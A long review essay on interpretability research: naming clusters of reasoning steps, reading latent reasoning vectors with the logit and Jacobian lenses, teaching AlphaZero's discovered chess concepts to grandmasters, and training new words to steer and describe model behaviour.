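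All five groups have names, including the late ones, but the names are unreliable. The third group is called "Answer Synthesis" but described as comparing options, while the last is called "Detailed Option Evaluation" but described as reaching a conclusion. These two labels appear to be swapped. Yu and colleagues say that answers usually go from scenario description to option evaluation to answer synthesis, but their table lists answer synthesis before option evaluation. They didn't ask anyone to sort new steps using the labels.

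The groups may also reflect little more than how much text came before. For each step t, the researchers put the final-layer vectors of its tokens, shortened to 128 numbers each, into the rows of a table Xₜ. They then calculated

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + XₜᵀXₜ

and clustered the steps by the 64 largest eigenvalues of Gₜ. These measure how far all the vectors so far extend along their main directions. Each new step can only raise them or leave them unchanged, so a late step gets larger numbers than an early one in the same answer, whatever it says. The eigenvalues also leave out which directions the vectors point in, and with them much of the content. K-means may simply have cut a continuous quantity into five pieces. Clustering the steps by the number of tokens so far would show whether the same groups appear.

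### Categories of sentences

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, avoided this problem by averaging the activation vectors within each sentence. They studied nine "thinking" models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. For each model, they collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and trained sparse autoencoders on the averaged vectors. The autoencoders had only 5 to 50 features, with three active per sentence, so each feature had to cover a broad category.

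Venhoff and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini 200 sentences from each category and had it write a title and description. They used GPT-4.1-mini to produce three scores. Consistency is how accurately it could use the title and description to tell whether a sentence belonged to a category (measured by F1). Completeness is its rating, out of ten, of how well sentences fit their categories. Independence is the share of category pairs that it judged to have clearly different functions. The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. Because the scores were rescaled within each model studied, these averages show which settings worked best for a model but not how good the labels were.

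In a more informative comparison, a person labelled all 15 categories for one model without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight pairs matched, six matched partly and one did not match. The person tended to describe the subject of the sentences, as in "Calculate physical properties", where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues prefer the second kind of label, but their instructions told o4-mini to look for the function of the sentences. Both labels may fit the same examples, and sentences that apply a formula outside physics would help to decide between them. People and GPT-4.1-mini agreed only moderately on the three scores, at 0.45 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

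Some labels would also be hard to tell apart in use. The list of categories in one worked example includes both "Performing Calculations" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".

When Venhoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder five times with different random seeds, 93 per cent of its features matched a feature from another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found a far smaller share of matches for large autoencoders. However, Venhoff and colleagues also report that different features within a single autoencoder usually had cosines near 1. If that was true in these five runs, two features could count as a match without representing the same category.

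They also tested whether the categories are useful for changing what a model does. They took each thinking model's base model, which is the same model before it was trained to write long reasoning, and trained one vector per category to push it towards sentences of that kind. Wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, a program looked up the thinking model's category and added the matching vector to the base model's activations. For the four thinking models trained with rewards for correct answers, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base and thinking models. The largest base model went from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 97.2 per cent for its thinking version. In the two pairs where they also tried choosing the category at random, random choice closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap.

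So it matters which category's vector the program adds. It is less clear that these particular categories matter, because the researchers didn't train vectors for a different division of the sentences into the same number of groups. For models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, the method closed only about 11 per cent of the gap, although their categories scored about as well.

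### The text supplies the names

In both studies, the names for groups came from reading sentences the model had written. In an example from Yu and colleagues, step 2 begins "Consider the options" and step 4 begins "Choose the most logical option". Anyone could name those steps without looking at an activation vector, and the last step is as easy to name as the first. The Analogator produced no text at its second step, so Blank could use only the letters and the vectors.

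These results therefore don't show whether late activation vectors are easier or harder to interpret than early ones. The names describe what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed. One could cluster the sentences by their words alone and see how many of the same categories appear. Any category found only by clustering the activation vectors would be better evidence about the model's internal organisation.

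### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps never become text. A language model normally converts its final-layer vector into a score for every token, chooses one token, and takes that token's vector as its next input. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out, the choice discards whatever else the final-layer vector represented, such as other plausible next steps. Two methods called Coconut and CODI skip the choice. If h is the final-layer vector, then

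ordinary model: next input = the vector of the chosen token

Coconut: next input = h

CODI: next input = g(h)

where g is a small network that learns along with the model. After a fixed number of these steps, usually six, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer. The Analogator did something similar when it copied its hidden vector from step 1 into the input for step 2.

Both methods start from written solutions. Coconut first trains a model to write out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages. CODI trains a model to solve problems with written steps and with latent ones at the same time, and pushes the hidden vectors just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

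### Reading a vector as a word

The usual tool for reading latent steps is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a hidden vector as if the model were about to choose a token from it. The model already has a table W with one row per token, which it uses to score tokens at its final layer. The logit lens applies the same table to any vector h:

probabilities = softmax(W × LN(h))

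LN rescales the vector as the model normally does before scoring, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the rescaled vector is (2, 1) and the only tokens are "8" with the row (1, 0), "16" with (0, 1) and "the" with (−1, 0). The scores are 2, 1 and −2, which give probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent, so the logit lens would give "8" for this vector.

The method returns a top token for every vector, even a random one, so that token is weak evidence unless it has a high probability or has been compared with controls. The method also describes vectors with single tokens, so it may miss anything that takes a phrase to describe. Researchers have also tried activation verbalizers, which produce whole sentences, on arithmetic that a model doesn't write out.

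### A small model, one vector at a time

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. They made 1,000 problems from 20 templates, each with two intermediate results. In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and each member then recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

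They then used activation patching, replacing one latent vector at a time with an average from other problems. Some averages came from problems with the same intermediate results and others from problems with different ones.

| Latent vector | Logit lens | Average from problems with the same results | Average from problems with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and fourth | Mostly unclear, with low probabilities | No effect | No effect |
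| Third | First result (8) | No effect | Accuracy falls |
| Fifth | Second result (16) | No effect | Accuracy falls |
| Last two | Mostly unclear, with low probabilities | No effect | No effect |

This is the sharper kind of patching test, which swaps vectors both within and between groups. If we group the fifth vectors by their intermediate result, each group has an exact name, such as "16", and the model's answer depends on which group the vector belongs to. Replacing the fifth vector sometimes produced the answer that the new result implied, far more often than a random vector did. The answer didn't always match the new result, probably because the model could still work out the original answer from the prompt.

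The other vectors are still unexplained. Cywinski and colleagues suggest that they may represent general mathematical computations. Replacing the last two with random vectors didn't hurt performance, so the model doesn't seem to need them for these problems. The first, second and fourth could still hold information common to all the problems, since an average from similar problems would preserve it.

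In another test, the researchers obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over many versions of the problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally. Averaged latent vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so those results account for most of what the latent vectors contribute. The post also lists linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value from a vector, as a method but doesn't report separate results for them.

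Cywinski and colleagues warn that larger models trained on broader tasks may be much harder to interpret. CODI learns to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which may make the vectors resemble words. A model that learned latent reasoning from rewards alone might not develop vectors that researchers can read with the logit lens. Cywinski and colleagues also used templates that fixed the number of steps, so they knew which results to look for.

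### Recovering whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for complete solutions instead of single results. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent steps each, on arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles. They first ended the reasoning early to check whether the models needed the latent steps. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so there was little reason to interpret those steps. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of the steps.

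For the arithmetic problems, the researchers took the logit lens's ten most likely tokens for each latent vector. A program then worked backwards from the answer to see whether the numbers in a known correct solution appeared in a possible order. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found a correct solution 65 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent if it could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, the figures were 8 to 17 per cent and 65 to 71 per cent. These models mostly stored results, not the numbers used to calculate them.

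As a control, the researchers looked for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. The best of five such solutions was found only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. This control is weaker than it looks, because a question's numbers are much more likely to fit its own solution than another problem's. Wrong solutions made from the same question's numbers would be a harder test.

The second method deals with this problem and doesn't need a known solution. It takes the most likely whole number at each latent vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the prompt and checks whether the latent result changes as the calculation predicts. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, each step passed at least one of three checks in 93 per cent of correct answers, and all three in 67 per cent. The method worked much less often for wrong answers. For the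 Coconut version of Llama, the success rate was up to 49 percentage points lower, so a method that works on one model may miss much of what happens in another.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models mostly carry out solutions people would recognise. They add that this may result from training on written solutions, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning in some other way.

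### Early and late latent steps

None of this work tests whether groups of late latent vectors are harder for people to describe than groups of early ones. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest comparison. It reports how often the tokens the logit lens reads from each latent step include an intermediate result from the written solution. The table gives the percentages for models built on GPT-2. The "pause" model receives the same learned inputs for every problem in place of its own earlier vectors. The last column is for a model that had learned only written reasoning and was then forced to take latent steps.

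| Latent step | CODI | Coconut | Pause model | Written reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 65.4 | 51.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 30.4 | 60.0 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 70.1 | 29.2 | 58.6 | 36.2 |

In CODI, readable and unreadable steps alternate, and the last step is nearly as readable as the first. Coconut also alternates, but less sharply. The readable steps become slightly less readable in every column, but this decline is much smaller than the change between the Analogator's two steps. The measure counts any result from the solution, so a late vector may score by repeating an early result.

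The alternation disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on CODI with Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't a general rule. The Llama model that had learned only written reasoning was the closest match to the Analogator. Its rate fell from 59 per cent at the first step to 2 per cent at the last. But nobody had trained that model to take latent steps, so its later vectors may simply have degenerated.

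*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that in calculations with four or more steps, CODI's latent vectors usually kept only the last one or two intermediate results.

Steps that are readable more often can contribute less to a model's accuracy. The pause model's steps were readable 62 per cent of the time overall, compared with 42 per cent for CODI's. Removing the steps lowered accuracy from 26 to 21 per cent in the pause model and from about 42 to 25 per cent in CODI.

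Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, argue that early latent vectors matter most to the answer. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7 per cent of answers, and the figure fell as they kept more of the early ones. It would probably fall even if early vectors mattered no more than later ones, because keeping more vectors leaves the model closer to its normal state. With only the first vector kept, 8.7 per cent of answers still changed, which suggests that most of the effect came from the later ones. They also compared the vectors with written steps, but they report averages that don't separate early from late.

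### Clusters that only mark the step number

Aswal and colleagues also found very clear clusters in one version of Coconut, trained on its stages partly out of order. Its latent vectors for a logic task formed a separate cluster for each step, and the step number accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the GPT-2 version. Each cluster, early or late, has an obvious name, such as "step 3". But the latent steps had little effect on the answers. Removing all of them lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent, and made no difference in the Llama version, which had similar clusters.

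The arithmetic task looks more like the proposed explanation of the Analogator's second step, in which the vectors depend on combinations of two factors. For CODI on GPT-2, the step number accounted for 6 per cent of the variation, the problem for 46 per cent, and the combination of the two for the remaining 48 per cent. In the GPT-2 models that feed their vectors back, removing the combination generally did more harm than removing either of the other two parts.

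In the example about the team, the vector for the result 16 depends on both the problem and the step, but it can still be named because the model's vocabulary has a token for 16. The Analogator had no vocabulary, and English has no short word for the way a brim joins a particular letter. Whether a step is hard to describe may therefore depend on whether there is a ready-made word for its result, rather than on how late the step comes. Most of the readable results so far come from arithmetic, so latent reasoning about something other than numbers would be a better test.

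### Latent steps built from words

Some researchers have tried to attach words to latent steps in advance. Their method relies on the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens and was introduced by Anthropic researchers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens treats a middle-layer vector as if it were at the final layer, whereas the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over many texts. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the Jacobian lens's top tokens therefore show what a vector tends to make the model say across contexts rather than in one particular context. The lens gives every token a direction in each layer.

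In *J-CoT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use these directions to pass information between latent steps. At the end of each step, the program approximates the hidden vectors as weighted sums of token directions, with no negative weights. It passes only the weights forward and rebuilds the vectors from them at the start of the next step. On every benchmark, the method matched or beat the best of the other latent-reasoning methods they tested, without any extra training of the connections between steps. Much of what a model needs to carry from one step to the next may therefore fit into weights on ordinary tokens.

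A person might still not understand a step from its list of weighted tokens. Wu and colleagues say that the method doesn't require the tokens to be complete concepts, and the model still computes with its full hidden vectors within each step. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which Jacobian lens readings suggested that a model was following a particular strategy, but interventions on the same directions didn't support that interpretation.

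## AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts, taught to grandmasters

If people can learn a category from examples, researchers may not need a name for it. Laina and colleagues' participants recognised image clusters this way, but most of those clusters were also easy to describe. Chess is a harder test, because the best programs play far better than any person and may rely on ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's hidden layers for new ideas and used puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters. Afterwards all four chose the program's move more often. We can't tell from the study whether they learned particular concepts or only a general habit of looking for the kind of move AlphaZero plays.

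AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program then uses the network to explore sequences of moves before choosing a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could still predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. They also looked for patterns in them without using labels. According to Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, most of the patterns from the later layers remain uninterpreted.

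### A direction that separates good lines from bad ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a direction in activation space, which other researchers would call a feature. To find new concepts, they needed positions that drew on unusual knowledge in AlphaZero. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), AlphaZero played 1,308 games from varied openings, and the researchers kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. Both versions were stronger than any person. The better one was rated only 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so their disagreements probably involved knowledge AlphaZero gained late in training.

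In each position, the search produces a preferred line and several rejected ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation vector after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the vector after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t from 1 to T

The product v · z multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds the results. The preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected one after every move. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v keeps most of them at zero, much as the sparsity term does in an autoencoder. The problem is convex, so an answer that small changes can't improve is the best possible.

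If the constraints are taken literally, a v of all zeros would satisfy every one with an objective value of zero, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The following invented example uses three units and a minimum gap of 1.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| After two moves | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

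The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. The third unit also separates the lines after one move, but not after two.

Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 units, and a single position supplies far fewer constraints than that. Some direction will nearly always fit, so finding one proves little. The researchers acknowledge that many of their directions apply to only one position or repeat ideas people already have.

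Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts with names, a set of standard strategic themes. Directions learned from some examples of these themes satisfied the constraints on 92 per cent of the remaining examples. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along one of these directions could also help it solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the direction. The paper doesn't report this puzzle test for the unnamed concepts.

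### The teachability filter

The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. Schut and colleagues searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for those in which the direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. It could already play chess but presumably had not learned the concept.

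The researchers trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest. In the examples they plot, 50 passes through a small set of positions raised the student to a level that AlphaZero took roughly 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play.

Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less. However, students trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The concept's positions were therefore good training material in general, which could be true even if they had no single idea in common.

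This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it isn't clear how many candidates were impossible to teach and how many were already familiar to earlier versions of AlphaZero. Either way, the survivors can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. This stage would also have removed any concept that AlphaZero uses but that can't be taught by example, and those concepts are the most likely to be beyond human vocabulary.

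### The novelty filter

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and used a relative of PCA to find the main directions of each set of activation vectors. They then rebuilt every concept's v as a weighted sum of the first k directions from each set:

novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

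A concept passed only if this was positive for every k they tried. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

A positive score is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. The researchers found the concepts in AlphaZero's own games, which makes the concepts easier to rebuild from those games. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could also pass. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they thought describing a concept in words would make it seem misleadingly similar to ideas people already have, and a truly new concept might need a new word.

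### Three phases of puzzles

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Each studied three or four concepts, and different players mostly got different ones. Each of the three phases had four puzzles per concept. In phase 1 the players looked for the best move in each position. In phase 2 they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's lines. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player evidently counts the first set twice.

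| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The first player accounted for nearly half of the 11 extra correct answers. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

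Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. If that standard error describes the variation between concepts, it can't be right, because eleven extra puzzles spread over eight gains, three ties and two losses give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than reported. If gains and losses had been equally likely, at least eight gains in the ten results that weren't ties would happen about one time in 18.

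The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, so the second set should not have been systematically easier. But the study lacked a control, because each player took the final test only on concepts they had studied. The players had studied different concepts, so each could also have tried some of another's puzzles. If they had improved equally on those, that would have meant the lessons taught something general, such as a willingness to consider moves that look wrong.

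Schut concedes this in the thesis and gives two replies. One is that top players already work with chess programs constantly, so a few more puzzles shouldn't change their general approach much. This is plausible, but the student networks also improved on positions outside the concept they had studied. The other is that general learning would be valuable too. That is true if the aim is better chess. As some evidence for this, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players improved after AlphaGo's unconventional play led them to break with traditional strategies. But if the grandmasters improved in the same general way, the puzzles didn't teach them what any particular direction in AlphaZero's hidden layers represents.

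The scores could also understate what the players learned. In phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut suggests they fell back on familiar strategies. Without a count of how often players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another in phase 1, we can't tell whether the lessons made this more common.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

One player solved none of four puzzles on a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the phase 1 puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This leads to the grandmaster's position, except that Black has had a free pawn move.

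Black's free pawn move weakens the defences around the king, although a free move normally helps. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because it provokes the pawn move, which gives White's pawns something to attack.

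In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. It stops a Black knight from advancing and prepares a pawn push in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". Of the two moves the player found in phase 3, one forced a Black rook into a passive position and the other prevented White's pawns from advancing.

The researchers describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description fits a great deal of strong chess, and they admit that it is "not immediately clear what the exact commonality between these examples is". The grandmaster and the researchers could explain each move well once they had seen the lines, but none of them could explain why these positions belong together.

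The study did not measure coherence, or whether players could see that a concept's positions belong together, because it asked them to find moves, not to pick out those positions from others. A describability test would be just as easy to run. Another grandmaster could read the researchers' description, without any examples, and try the same phase 3 puzzles. Chess suits both kinds of test because every puzzle has a move to compare with the player's answer, whereas most clusters in language models come with no such task.

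A puzzle may fail to teach a concept even when the player likes the solution, as happened with a second concept, gaining space while behind in material. In phase 1, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move and wrote approvingly of its plan. In phase 3, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that keeps the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed there and keeps advancing.

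### Linking new concepts to old ones

Schut and colleagues also tried to relate the unnamed concepts to named ones. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent, through words such as "fun" and "warmth". They measured how strongly each concept was present in 2,000 positions, then predicted each unnamed concept from the named ones and each named concept from the unnamed ones. They drew a link wherever the relationship was statistically significant. The concept behind the bishop move was linked to "space" and "recapture".

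Each concept has too many links for them to define it. The graph has 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or about 228 for each of its 791 concepts, and the researchers discuss only the strongest few. They did test whether the links were meaningful for two concepts, and in both cases a student trained on the concept's positions improved more on five linked concepts than on five unlinked ones. A list of related ideas may help a player get started, but "space and recapture" would not be enough to identify the bishop move.

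### Later work on chess

Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster study with more players or a control group. Schut says the four players tried only about 10 per cent of the concepts that passed the filters, so a repeat could use many others.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent from deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations", which would support Schut and colleagues' decision to search late layers for unnamed concepts. But the deeper layers may just have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move, as the last layer did in the experiment with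 belief states.

Lomasov and colleagues also point out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied drops from a rating of 2750 to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Puzzles from Chess960 would show whether AlphaZero's concepts hold outside the kinds of position in which it learned them.

Press and Golubev had language models describe in words and code what good positions share, without using the chess program's activations. A model receives four positions from lines that keep an advantage and four from lines that lose it. It then writes a rule, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", as a small program that returns true or false. The rule must classify 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad, and eight that follow a good line until one weak move spoils it. The rule's score is its lowest accuracy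 across the three groups.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent on average when asked directly. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model build a collection of general rules by testing them on 200,000 positions, then picks those that best fit the case. This raised the score to 29.6 per cent, the highest among eight models. But guessing at random on each position would average about 35 per cent, so the scores can't be read like exam marks. Real rules do worse than random guessing because they tend to give the same answer for all the closely related boards in a test, and a rule that is always true gets every bad position wrong.

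An older method that starts from a chess network's activations did little better than asking directly. It measures 21 named concepts in the hidden layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and gives the five most relevant ones to a language model, which writes a commentary. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, the method scored 5.1 per cent. Accurately reading familiar concepts from a hidden layer may therefore miss most of what makes one line of play better than another.

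Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's 59.9 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9, includes 50 per cent, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. No player had to use the explanations to find a move, so we don't know whether a written rule would have taught Schut and colleagues' grandmasters more than the puzzles did.

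## New words for concepts a language model already has

Schut and colleagues thought that a truly new concept might need a new word. Been Kim, a member of that team, has since helped to make the same case for AI in general. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), a position paper, argues that people and models need shared new words, or neologisms. A follow-up study trained such words and found that they control a model's answers well. But the researchers had chosen the concepts in advance, so the method has mostly labelled concepts rather than discovered them.

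### The argument from vocabulary

The premise is that people and models divide up the world differently. Some of a model's concepts may have no human counterpart, and even the familiar-looking ones probably differ from ours in detail. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked sentiment fairly well, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

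They also argue that words lead people towards a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and gives the listener almost no information. People can also combine words. Someone with a word for the model's concept of a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense and also short.

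Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that existing words are enough, because a long description can stand in for a missing word. But they argue that repeating the description every time would be cumbersome, as it would be if English had no word for "house". Their case for new words therefore rests more on convenience than on any limit to what people can express, and it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They also accept that people can refer to a concept before they understand it, so a new word doesn't explain anything by itself.

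Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and ours to widen rather than narrow as models improve, because a system that outperforms people can do things they don't yet know how to do. That is plausible, but a system can outperform people without having new concepts. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster just by examining more moves.

### Training one new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They added one token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, or input vector, started as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They froze the rest of the model, so training could change only the new embedding. The model never receives the new word's spelling, so the word's meaning has to come from the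 training examples.

The examples came from 700 varied questions, each used three times. The researchers added a request to each question, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. They then paired each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A stronger model wrote the preferred answer, following a plain instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected answer was Gemma's usual one.

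The training loss rewards the embedding for making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less so. In the form used by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on the model Mistral 7B, it comes to

loss = −log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC)

C is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, R is the same for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Before training, C and R are zero and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, C = 5 and R = −5, the loss falls to 0.44. If C is −5 and R is −15, the difference between C and R is still 10, but the loss is 1.44 because the second term penalises making the preferred answer less likely.

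Adding a new word to Mistral meant training 4,096 numbers, compared with 3.4 million for a common lightweight form of fine-tuning. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't include the new word.

### How well the words worked

The table gives results for seven words on 100 new questions. "Gap closed" is 0 per cent if Gemma's answers do not change and 100 per cent if they match the training examples. For short answers, the gap closed was 105 per cent, and the answers averaged about 55 words. The last two columns are for Gemma's own descriptions of each word, discussed below.

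| Concept | Measure | Usual answers | Training examples | Gap closed by new word | By long description | By best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
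| Refusal | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five concepts chosen at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. The concepts included references to islands and forms of the word "write". A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its fluency and whether it addressed the question. Answers to prompts with the new words averaged 1.54 to 1.91, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for prompts that spelled out the concept and 0.4 or less for prompts that didn't mention it.

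All twelve concepts started as short English phrases, so these results show that a new word can carry a concept, but they don't show that existing words can't. In Park and colleagues' repeat, a plain instruction closed 94.8 per cent of the gap for short answers, and the new word closed 95.5. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7 per cent against 69.2. The position paper makes a better case for new words. An earlier Gemma model never produced a long answer within a stated range of lengths when asked plainly, but it often did when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request.

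Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word, "likely", for a concept that has no obvious English instruction. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers. The preferred answers for "likely" were ones to which Gemini, a stronger Google model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Requests for a likely answer succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt gave five examples instead of a trained word.

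However, requests for a short answer produced likely ones 72 per cent of the time, so "likely" may mostly have come to mean "short". Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model rarely gave short answers when they asked for likely answers with more numbers. But only 24 per cent of the answers to those requests were likely. The word did have some effect, because asking only for more numbers produced likely answers 10 per cent of the time.

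### Asking the model what the word means

The new words appeared in Gemma's training only in requests, without definitions. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about the word for wrong answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They call this self-verbalization.

A model can give a fluent description that has nothing to do with its computations. Barez and colleagues list this among the main failures of self-reports, along with answers that change when someone rewords the question. They recommend checking self-reports against independent evidence. Hewitt and colleagues use a check called plug-in evaluation, in which they replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measure how much of the gap the description closes. For example, Gemma gave "precise" as a synonym for the short-answer word, and "Give me a precise answer" closed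 48 per cent of the gap.

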